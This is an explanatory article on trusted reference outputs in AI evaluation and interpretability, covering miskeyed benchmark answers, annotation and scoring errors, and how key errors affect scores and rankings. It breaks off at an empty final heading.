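# Trusted Reference Outputs in AI Evaluation and Interpretability

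## What is a trusted reference output?

A reference is any output or label that researchers hold fixed and compare other things against, whether they treat it as correct or only as a standard of comparison. When researchers evaluate an AI system, the reference may be a recorded answer, a person's label or another model's response. In interpretability research, which tries to explain the computations inside a model, it is often the model's own normal output. A reference is trusted only if there are grounds for relying on it beyond the fact that someone recorded it.

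PHYBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with scored answers) of physics problems that run up to olympiad difficulty. In one problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres and a fourth identical ball on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The reference answer, which is the answer the benchmark records as correct for this item, is √6·P/18. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The benchmark's scoring program, which compares two formulas by the edits that would turn one into the other, gave this answer a zero. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review failures like this one in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, and the reviewer noted that the two expressions are algebraically the same. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer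 by √6 gives the reference answer.

An evaluation starts with an input (here the problem) and a reference. The model's output is compared with the reference and scored, and someone draws a conclusion from many scores. In the rope problem the comparison failed, and the error carried through to the score and the conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.5% on the 100 PHYBench questions that Ansari and colleagues ran, which makes the model look poor at physics. After the physicists discarded 13 flawed questions and an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models) replaced the scoring program, the average was 90.2%. The physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so discarding some of them was bound to raise its score. But even with all 13 counted as failures, the average would be 78.5%.

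Suppose instead that the comparison had worked but the answer key, the full set of reference answers, had mistakenly listed 18 as 16. The model's correct reply would again have scored zero. Holding a reference fixed means settling it before the measurement, applying it to every system, and not changing it when a system's output differs from it. If the system's output on an item is y and the reference is r, the score is some function s(y, r). The true answer t is not an input to that function, so a mismatch between y and r counts as the system's error, whichever of the two is wrong. Adding more questions does not help, because averaging reduces random error but does not correct miskeyed items (items whose recorded answer is wrong).

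Someone has to go back to t to tell the cases apart. When the physicists did this for the three benchmarks that draw on public sources, they attributed only four of 152 apparent failures to the model. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports the same problem in benchmarks for extracting data from documents, where many apparent model errors were mistakes in the supplied "ground-truth" output.

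A bad reference distorts people's scores in the same way. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people read medical images with and without help from an AI model. Without the model, they scored 60.4% against the dataset's original labels and 78.4% against an independent radiologist reference. AI assistance looked like a strong improvement under the original labels, but under the independent reference, readers scored 80.8% with AI, a gain of 2.4 points that was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.178).

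### Five kinds of reference

The rope problem has a recorded answer. The counterpart in programming is an executable test, which runs the candidate program and checks what it does. A recorded answer is wrong if its author made a mistake, or if the question allows several answers and the key contains only one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes an item on Japanese business etiquette in which the response labeled as the better of two claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Benchmark makers freeze such labels at release, and later benchmarks copy them, including the errors. Software can also corrupt correct labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loading program that flipped some of the decisions made by human contract reviewers. A test is wrong if it demands something the task never mentioned, or if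 it never runs the part of the program that is broken.

Whether a recorded label is wrong also depends on what property it is meant to record. If a source document contains a mistaken date and a model asked about the document gives the right one, the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the document. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) argues that benchmarks for invented content should specify whether their labels track factual correctness or faithfulness, and it counts label errors only for factual correctness.

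Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to record. Evaluators can instead choose one model as the anchor model, collect its response to every prompt, and ask people or an LLM judge whether each other model's response is better. The anchor's responses don't have to be right, only useful for comparison. If the anchor is so weak that every model beats it nearly every time, evaluators can't use the win rates to tell the models apart. And if the company behind the anchor changes it without changing its name, win rates from before and after the change aren't comparable.

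In interpretability, the reference is often the output of the unmodified model. A researcher who suspects that a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections, carries out a certain behaviour can switch off the rest of the model and check whether the output stays the same. If the unmodified model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", then "Sydney" is the reference, and a circuit that produces "Canberra" has failed, even though Canberra is the correct answer. The unmodified model's output accurately records what the model did, but it can still be the wrong reference. The prompt may not bring out the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, or the output may vary from run to run while the researcher uses only one run.

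Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a model, by hand or through training, so that they know the right explanation before they test an interpretability method. For example, they might set the weights of a small network by hand so that it counts brackets, then check whether the method finds the counter. If they use training instead, the model may learn to produce the intended outputs in a different way, and a method that correctly described what the model learned would be penalized.

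The hardest references to obtain are labels for a hidden state, and deception is the main example. A researcher instructs a model to conceal a fact, the model gives a false answer, and the researcher adds the transcript to a dataset as "deceptive". The researcher then uses such labels to score a detector that reads the model's internal activity. But the researcher observed only an instruction and a false answer. The label is wrong if the model didn't know better and would have given the same answer without the instruction. The label is also doubtful if the model was openly playing a part.

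### Ground truth and the reference standard

The most common name for a reference in machine learning is "ground truth", but the phrase is older than its use there. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced it to military reconnaissance, in which aircraft photographed a place from above and someone on the ground wrote down what was there. He found the phrase in American intelligence documents from January and February 1964, one of which defines it in a footnote as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors.

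People in remote sensing objected early to the term "ground truth". Williams (1972), in *Thermography*, wanted it purged from the literature because it implies that an interpreter need only look at a feature on the ground to learn the truth. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, preferred "surface observations" for more practical reasons. Collection errors had sometimes made ground truth data false, and bad timing could spoil even an accurate measurement. In work on lake and river temperatures, a gap of even two hours between the surface reading and the flight overhead was critical.

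Woodhouse takes a more modest term, "accepted reference value", from the measurement standard ISO 5725. The standard allows for cases where the true value can't be known exactly, and the accepted value can come from suitable reference materials, another measurement method, or a sample prepared to a known composition. Whatever the source, it has to be separate from the thing under test. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, a paper on satellite mapping for siting nuclear power plants, says the key factor in any accuracy assessment is the method of determining ground truth independently of the remote sensing data.

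Medicine takes a similar position and has clearer terms for it. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a set of rules for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. Under the rules, researchers should explain their choice of reference standard where alternatives exist, and report whether the people who assessed it could see the results of the new test. If they could, those results may have influenced the judgments that the new test is scored against.

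### Sensitivity, specificity and Kendall's tau

Evaluations of AI systems often use two measures from medicine, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test accepts, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it rejects. Suppose an LLM judge marks 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. If it accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers, its sensitivity is 90%. If it rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, its specificity is 75%.

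Errors in the reference can distort both numbers. If a judge makes no mistakes but the answer key lists eight of the 80 correct answers as wrong, the key has 72 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. The judge accepts all 72, so its sensitivity is 100%. But it rejects only 20 of the 28, so its specificity is 71%, because the key's eight errors are counted as the judge's. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* reports a shift of this kind with real data. When readers were scored against the independent reference instead of the original labels, their unaided sensitivity rose from 67.2% to 79.9% and their specificity from 53.6% to 72.9%.

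Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Go through every pair of ranked items, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D), and, if there are no ties, compute

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. On PHYBench, for example, the order before correction was Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5%), Claude Fable 5 (39.5%), GPT-5.6 Sol (26.5%). Afterwards it was GPT-5.6 Sol (90.2%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (89.9%), Claude Fable 5 (87.6%). Of the three pairs, only Gemini and Fable keep their order, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Tau ignores the size of the gaps, and the new leader is ahead by only one success in 348 attempts. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark in the same audit, each model gained between 24 and 31 points on the questions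 that remained after the audit. The order did not change, so tau is 1 even though the original scores were far too low.

### The regress of checking

A reference can be checked only against something else that one already trusts. The physicists who found faults in the benchmarks relied on their own derivations, which another physicist could check, and so on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a practical example. Its benchmark of code quality covers 54 directories, and people scored 15 of them. The researchers tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, then had it label the other 39. This used a language model's output as ground truth, which the paper argues against, and the stated reason is that there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

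One way to stop the regress is to look for agreement between answers reached independently. When Scale AI built a set of school mathematics problems, a second group of annotators solved each problem without seeing the original answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. If each solver errs on 5% of problems, and the errors are unrelated, both err on only 0.25%, and those problems stay in the set only if both solvers give the same wrong answer. This estimate doesn't hold if the errors are related, as when an ambiguous sentence misleads both solvers in the same way.

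The rope problem allows such a second route. The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so each lower ball pushes the top one along a line whose angle to the vertical has cosine √(2/3). Three such pushes of size N carry the weight P, so N = P/√6. The top ball pushes each lower ball outward with the horizontal part of that force, N/√3 = P/(3√2). The rope, turning round each lower ball, pulls it inward with √3·T. Setting the two equal gives T = P/(3√6), which matches both the key and the model's answer. The derivation assumes there is no friction between the balls, but only the surface they lie on is given as frictionless. Solvers who share the convention of ignoring friction between the balls make this assumption without noticing, so agreement between them doesn't test it.

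Agreement among language models does not guarantee that an answer is right, because the models can share the same mistake. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses an answer key written by GPT-5 Mini and argues that this is not circular. It claims that errors in the key affect all models equally and so leave rankings intact. This is mistaken, since a wrong reference answer lowers the score of a model that answers correctly but not of a model that makes the same error. A stronger argument is that if a reference answer had been wrong, at least one strong model from another company would have answered differently and lost marks, and on the items in question none did. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they could all repeat a mistake that is common in that text.

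How much sources agree depends on the label they are assigning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) built a reference for whether written chains of reasoning contained a genuine error. It combined physicists' annotations with a separate debate among language models, and used an adjudicator who could not see which source a judgment came from. The two sources agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, but on whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%. In the finished set, 24 of 237 chains reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a reference based only on final answers would have missed all of those errors.

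A reference output can also be trusted because of how the test item was made. Someone who multiplies two large primes and asks a system for the factors knows the answer without having to solve the problem. Planted mechanisms are trusted for the same reason, as is the prepared sample in the measurement standard. The procedure that made the items then needs checking, which is usually less work than checking each item.

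Proof is the third way to establish a trusted reference output, and the strongest where it is available. One line of algebra shows that P/(3√6) equals √6·P/18, without a panel. For longer arguments, a proof-checking program can verify every step, so we only have to trust the program and the formal statement it checks. A person still has to read that statement and decide whether it expresses the intended question.

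## How are reference answers made, and where do mistakes enter?

Few reference answers come with a proof. For most, an expert wrote the answer, a rule combined the labels of several annotators, a program computed it, someone copied it from an older dataset, or a language model generated it. The likely mistakes depend on the method.

### Expert authors

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They supplied an answer and a written solution with each question (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

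Before a question reached a human reviewer, several leading language models tried it, and the organizers rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions got through, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts. This filter favors hard questions, but also miskeyed ones, whose reference answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Fairly careful question writers can therefore end up with a poor answer key. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions are miskeyed and that the models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter then removes 76 sound questions and keeps 19. If all five miskeyed questions survive, they make up 21% of the remaining 24.

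Human review did not catch these errors. People with graduate degrees in the field reviewed each question one to three times, mainly to help its author improve it, and a second round of review determined which questions to include. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

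An expert working alone typically errs by making a slip in a long argument that nobody else works through. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database question about the smallest number of disk operations needed to combine two tables. The question ruled out storing intermediate results, but the question writer's solution counted only the pages left after filtering, as if the filtered table had been stored. When the condition is applied, the answer is 465.

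### Several annotators and a rule for disagreements

When labels call for judgment, benchmark makers often have two people label each item and send disagreements to a third. A rule then combines the labels into one, and a bad rule can produce wrong reference answers from careful labels. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) traces this problem in a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. The benchmark has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators, A and B, independently marked nearly all of them. Each mark, or span, has a start, an end and a type. The benchmark's makers kept both annotators' labels and the reference labels they released, and experts re-annotated 2,628 of the prompts from scratch.

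A third pass was meant to settle disagreements between A and B, but it covered only 65% to 85% of the prompts on which they disagreed. On the rest, the shipped labels were A's in 98.7% of cases because of an undocumented default. The default decided the labels in A's favour on 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones. Where the third pass did cover a disagreement, the shipped labels matched B's slightly more often than A's (42.3% against 38.5%), so A's overall advantage came from the default.

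Counting exact matches is enough to reveal such a tilt toward one annotator. On the re-annotated prompts, the released labels matched A's 83.4% of the time and B's 76.1%, while the experts' labels matched each annotator's about equally often, at 70.5%.

The experts' labels differed from the shipped ones on 22.0% of the prompts, from 17.3% in Portuguese to 29.9% in Arabic. To find out how much this mattered for scores, Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated A's labels as if they were a system's output, scored them against both references, and then did the same with B's. They used the F1 score:

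F1 = 2 × (spans in both) / (spans in the output + spans in the reference).

Under the strict rule, two spans match only if they have the same start, end and type. If a system marks ten spans, the reference has eight, and seven match, F1 is 14/18, or about 78 out of 100.

| | Scored against shipped labels | Scored against expert labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
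| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

Neither output changed, but A lost more than twice as many points as B, which erased its lead. In Hindi, A went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 behind, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Some of A's original advantage came from scoring A against labels copied from A. On the 135 prompts where the shipped labels copied neither annotator, A's lead was −0.09 points (interval −4.52 to 4.51). This is consistent with that explanation, but the interval is too wide to tell whether anything besides copying favoured A.

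The study has other limits. It scored human labels, and the two annotators shared guidelines and an employer. A model's score might move more or less than theirs did, depending on whether its habits resemble A's. The authors work for Centific, a data company whose client contracts keep the texts private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The evidence that the experts received a random sample is a statement in the pipeline's own records. A and B agreed more on that sample than on the whole set (84.5 points against 79.6), which suggests that the sample was somewhat easier than the rest.

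The expert labels are a second defensible reference, so 22.0% isn't an error rate either. Many of the differences may be matters of convention. For example, one annotator might mark "Dr. Anna Berg" as a name and another only "Anna Berg". When A and B marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that the annotators disagreed mostly about where spans begin and end. But their scoring gives no credit for partial overlap, so it can't distinguish boundary disagreements from spans that one annotator missed.

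Before release, the makers merged 25 types of personal information into 17, which hid a different problem. National identity numbers, tax identifiers and account numbers became a single class, although annotators had repeatedly confused two of these types. Their labels agreed after the merge, but nobody had resolved the confusion.

### Programs that compute the answer

When a program computes the reference answers, a mistake in its code affects every case that reaches the faulty line. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a system has to apply written rules to a case. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, the system has to calculate the tax a person owes. In one case, the form says to subtract $8,192 from $7,102 and to enter zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the reference answers left out the zero rule and carried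 −$1,090 forward, so the reference answer is a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owes $703. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. When Xiao and Cai rescored the saved responses of three models, each model gained between 15 and 25 accepted answers.

Rerunning the program that computed an answer key won't reveal mistakes in its code. OpenExempt is a benchmark about bankruptcy exemptions, the rules that let debtors keep some property from creditors. One task is to find the largest amount that each exemption can protect for each asset. In one case, an Arizona couple own a car worth $48,900. The exemption is $15,000 per person and spouses may combine theirs, so it can protect $30,000. The reference answer is $15,000 because the program applied the exemption only once. A rerun of the same code reproduced every published answer, including this one.

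The error also affects single debtors and married couples differently. For each pairing of an asset and an exemption that had a recorded limit on claims, Xiao and Cai tested whether a second claim would have protected more. It would have done so in none of the 65 pairings for single debtors but in 98 of the 148 for married couples, so a spot check of only single debtors would have missed the error. These counts rely on the benchmark's own notes about which exemptions apply, and no lawyer reviewed those notes for the audit.

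Later OpenExempt tasks give models these amounts as steps already solved. Xiao and Cai built a test from 69 such cases, with added assumptions about who owned what. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an accepted answer in 50 cases with the published amounts, 68 with corrected amounts, and all 69 with none. The other two models' scores changed much less. GPT-6 Luna went from 66 with the published amounts to 68 with the corrected ones, Gemma 4 31B went from 65 to 64, and both reached 69 with none. Each model answered each case only once per condition, so differences of one or two cases mean little, but Haiku's 18 additional correct answers are hard to attribute to chance.

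A program can also contain errors and still produce the right answer. DeonticBench, another benchmark in the audit, includes reference programs for its tax cases. In one case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent. The program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, but still reaches the correct total of $4,000. When Xiao and Cai removed the duplicate entry for Bob, the total fell to $2,000 and the tax came out wrong. Comparing final answers would not have exposed either error, and developers who use such programs as training data would pass both errors on to their models.

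Executable tests can be wrong in similar ways. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but its checking program allows 24 hours, so it accepts schedules that break the rule. Other faults are in how the answer is compared with the reference, as in the rope problem. The program that scores tax amounts in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero. Fixing both faults, without changing the answer key, raised the number of accepted answers for the three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

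Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, and they read selected cases with help from language models but not from subject-matter experts. Their examples show how such errors arise, but not how often, except for a few specific faults, such as the missing zero, that they traced through every case.

### Copied and generated answers

Mistakes can enter when questions and answers are copied, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Students collected its questions from freely available material online, including exams and textbook exercises. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked the original sources where they could find them. For some items, the answer was B in the source but C in MMLU. In college chemistry, some questions that ran over several lines were split incorrectly, so the end of the question became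 option A and the real option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to "the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark based on MMLU, inherited some of these errors.

Even a correct label can become unusable when the text around it changes. LegalBench reused answers from an older set of tax problems but showed models only excerpts from the law. In one case, the full law supports the answer, but the excerpt omits the tax rates needed to reach it. In PolicyGuardBench, a model reads a policy and a summary of an agent's actions, then decides whether the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. The summaries may have left out a detail that distinguished the cases, or some labels may be wrong. In the stricter version of the test set, any system that always gives the same answer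 to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels.

Copying within a benchmark can also introduce mistakes, especially when many items come from one template. The reference answer to a RuleArena question about basketball contracts gives "Team H" as the team that broke the rules, but no Team H appears in the case. The two preceding questions use the same template and include a Team H, so someone probably renamed the teams and forgot to update the answer.

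When a language model writes the answer key, as in the ERI benchmark, the typical error is one that other models share. Models can also influence a key that people approve. When Zhai and colleagues repaired HLE questions, a model could propose a new answer after seeing the old answer, the old solution and other models' earlier responses. Another model chose one of the proposals or rejected them all, and human experts made the final decision. The models were instructed not to guess, but a proposal made after reading earlier responses is not an independent check on them.

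### Wrong answers and ambiguous questions

A mistaken key and an ambiguous question both lower a good model's score, but they need different repairs. Gema and colleagues used an annotation procedure that distinguishes the two. An annotator first checks whether the question and the options are clear. If they are, the annotator checks whether exactly one option is correct, and only then whether the key lists that option. A formal logic item in MMLU fails the second check because two of its options, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, are equivalent, but the key accepts only the first. Another item is about how corrupt people in Ethiopia thought political parties were in 2013. *Our World in Data* supports MMLU's answer, but figures from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, conflict with it.

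A question with a numerical answer can also be ambiguous. In a RuleArena task about airline baggage, a passenger has five items and some free allowances, and the rules don't say which bags the allowances cover. Applying them to items 2 and 3 gives a total of $1,019, while applying them to items 2 and 5 gives $949. The reference program uses the cheaper arrangement, so an answer of $1,019 doesn't match the reference, even though the model may have applied every stated fee correctly.

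If the answer key is wrong but the question is sound, an evaluator can correct the key and rescore the existing responses, as Xiao and Cai did for the tax forms. Adding an instruction to minimize the baggage cost would make the airline question unambiguous, but it would also change the task, so the models would have to answer again. The evaluator could instead accept both answers and keep using the old responses, but then a careless one may be marked correct.

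Reviewers don't always agree on which kind of fault they have found. One HLE question concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips carry out the two calculations in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues classed this answer as incorrect and changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical rate. An engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could defend the original answer. The revision is a correction only if the question was about the algorithm rather than the hardware, and the question should have specified which.

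### Error rates in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

To estimate how many MMLU questions are faulty, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700. They found faults in more than 9% of them. But the subjects differ in size, so equal samples give small subjects too much weight. Suppose one subject has 1,500 questions, of which 5% are faulty, and another has 100, of which 57% are faulty. The average of the two rates is 31%, but only 132 of the 1,600 questions, about 8%, are faulty. The correction multiplies each subject's error rate by its share of all the questions and adds up the results:

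overall rate = Σ (questions in subject k / all questions) × (error rate in subject k).

By this measure, 6.49% of MMLU questions have errors. That includes unclear questions and questions with several correct answers, so the share of miskeyed questions is lower. The study's most quoted figure, 57%, is for virology alone, the subject with the highest error rate, and only a little over half of those errors are miskeyed questions.

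These rates also depend on who does the checking. In five subjects with many errors, Cohen's kappa measured agreement among three annotators, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether an item had a fault, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality and 0.67 for virology. With different annotators, the virology rate might well have been noticeably higher or lower than 57%.

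The first widely reported estimate of HLE's error rate came from FutureHouse, a research organization that examined only chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind HLE, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Neither figure is a good guide to the error rate in HLE's mathematics questions, where a reviewer can't check an answer by looking up a paper.

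Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each one, several models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions, 73% of the set, do not all have wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. Many uncertain questions may be fine, since the reviewers accepted a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound.

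The paper's percentages for particular subjects are easy to misread for the same reason. Its figure of 36.8% invalid answers in mathematics covers only the mathematics questions that failed the first review.

The model scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect a score. If only repaired questions and answers change a model's accuracy, its gain on the whole set equals its gain on the repaired items multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the repaired items, which implies a share of 26%. Of the other six models compared, four also give 26%, and two give 24% and 29%. So the team found and repaired a fault in the question or answer for about a quarter of HLE's text-only questions. This estimate includes formatting faults in the question, which may not have misled anyone, and leaves out any errors among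 the uncertain items.

The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the comparison included one of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Its overall gain of 8.2 points was near the low end of the range, 7.8 to 11.5, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it. It is harder to tell whether they favoured language models in general, because models helped to propose the new answers.

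## How accurate must reference answers be for scores and rankings to hold?

About 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, as were about a quarter of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam before the repairs. Whether this many errors matter depends on what one wants to conclude from the scores.

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's items are miskeyed, and that a model has accuracy a on the rest. On a miskeyed item, the model scores only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which happens at some rate r. The correctly keyed items make up 1 − e of the benchmark, so the observed score is

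s = (1 − e)a + er.

A model that always answers correctly has a = 1 and r = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 5% of the items are miskeyed, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching wrong answers in the key. This might happen because the model makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or because the key was in its training data.

### When the order changes

The gap between two models is

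s1 − s2 = (1 − e)(a1 − a2) + e(r1 − r2).

If both models match wrong reference answers at the same rate, the last term is zero, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − e and the order stays the same. A 10-point lead becomes 9.5 points if 5% of the items are miskeyed, and 7 points if 30% are.

If model 2 matches wrong answers more often, it can overtake a better model 1. This happens when

e(r2 − r1) > (1 − e)(a1 − a2).

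If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a worse model can outrank a better one. Suppose model 1 gets 98% of the items with correct reference answers right and never matches a wrong reference answer, while model 2 gets 97% right and matches half of the wrong reference answers. Model 1 then scores 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%, and model 2 scores 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 94.65%. Model 2 leads if it matches more than 19% of the wrong reference answers. If only 1% of the reference answers were wrong, it would have to match more than 99% of the wrong ones to lead.

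Researchers sometimes test a ranking by flipping labels at random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering many countries, did this 1,000 times with its LLM judge's labels. The rankings hardly changed. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged between 0.933 and 0.975. But random flips affect all models about equally, and the formula predicts a stable order in that case. The paper notes that the test doesn't rule out systematic bias.

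### The worst case

Even if r is unknown, correcting the key can't move any score by more than e. Let c be the share of the miskeyed items that the model actually answers correctly. After the correction, the model scores c on those items instead of r, so its total changes by e(c − r), where c and r both lie between 0 and 1.

Correcting wrong reference answers can move two models' scores in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by up to 2e. For example, if one item in a benchmark of N items has a wrong reference answer, and model 1 answered correctly while model 2 matched the wrong reference, correcting it raises model 1's score by 1/N and lowers model 2's by 1/N, which changes the gap by 2/N.

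A lead of more than 2e therefore holds no matter which reference answers are wrong, but few leads are that large. If all of MMLU's faulty questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, 2e would be 13 points.

The limit is tighter for two models that mostly give the same answers. Where their answers are identical, correcting the key changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If the models differ on only 3% of the items, the gap can't move by more than 6 points, however bad the key is. Checking only the items on which they differ is enough to find out which model is better on the benchmark.

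### Rankings that barely moved

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) provided early evidence about real errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which examined the test data of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged items whose recorded label a trained model confidently rejected. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets and was 5.8% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Removing the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged.

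The study also gives real values of r and c. For 1,428 mislabeled photographs, most workers agreed on a different label. NASNet-large matched the wrong label on 19.6% of these photographs and the corrected one on 66.3%. The much smaller ResNet-18 matched the wrong label on 6.5% and the corrected one on 82.4%. Judged on these photographs alone, NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th after the correction, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

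But these photographs were only 2.9% of the test set, not counting photographs for which the workers found no clear label. Correcting their labels adds e(c − r), or about 2.2 points, to ResNet-18's score and 1.4 points to NASNet-large's. A relative change of 0.9 points can reorder models only if their scores are close.

Northcutt and colleagues warned that a few more label errors would change which model is best. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabeled photographs made up 9% of the test set. ResNet-18 is 9 to 16 points more accurate on these photographs, depending on the version of ResNet-50. At 9% of the set, that lead offsets a deficit of at most 1.5 points on the other photographs, so the warning applies only to models that are already close in accuracy.

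The method used to find the errors also affects r and c. The algorithm flagged ImageNet photographs using a ResNet-50, and proposed that model's preferred class as the new label. It was therefore less likely to flag errors that the ResNet-50 would have repeated, which probably makes r lower and c higher than they would be across all mislabeled photographs. Experts who checked a random sample of unflagged photographs found a problem with 16% of the labels, mostly because the photograph showed several objects. The comparison of rankings doesn't cover these problems.

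Rankings can survive much higher error rates. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied benchmarks built from the images that earlier models got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter. The share of mislabeled images after a filter is

share before × (share of mislabeled images that pass) / (share of all images that pass).

People have relabeled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and judging by the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones are wrong. Guo kept only the photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. These were 3.8% of the set, and 61% of those with a clear new label were mislabeled. These figures imply that the filter kept about 21% of the mislabeled photographs and less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones.

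About half of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this kind, come from ImageNet. For 32% of those, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong. Guo tested 103 models, and the best one made 51% of its errors on such images.

When Guo corrected the labels to accept only the classes that people had found in each photograph, the model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The new labels turned 26% of the model's errors into successes, which added about 9 points. They also turned 13% of its successes into errors, which removed about 8 points, because the model had been given credit for naming objects that weren't there.

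The ranking also changed little. Kendall's tau between the old and new orders was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. With so many wrong labels, this is possible only if most models gained and lost similar amounts, or if their scores were too far apart for the differences to change their order.

Other conclusions were less stable. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on a hard test set with what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. Correcting ImageNet-Hard raised this measure from −3.7 to +2.1 points for 22 models trained on images paired with text, so they went from worse than expected to better. Vision-language models had supplied some of those corrections. On the half that people had relabeled, the measure rose from −12.5 to −8.4, so the models still did worse than expected.

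The human labels are also open to dispute. Two relabelings of ImageNet disagree on 14% of the photographs about whether the original label is right.

### Rankings that did move

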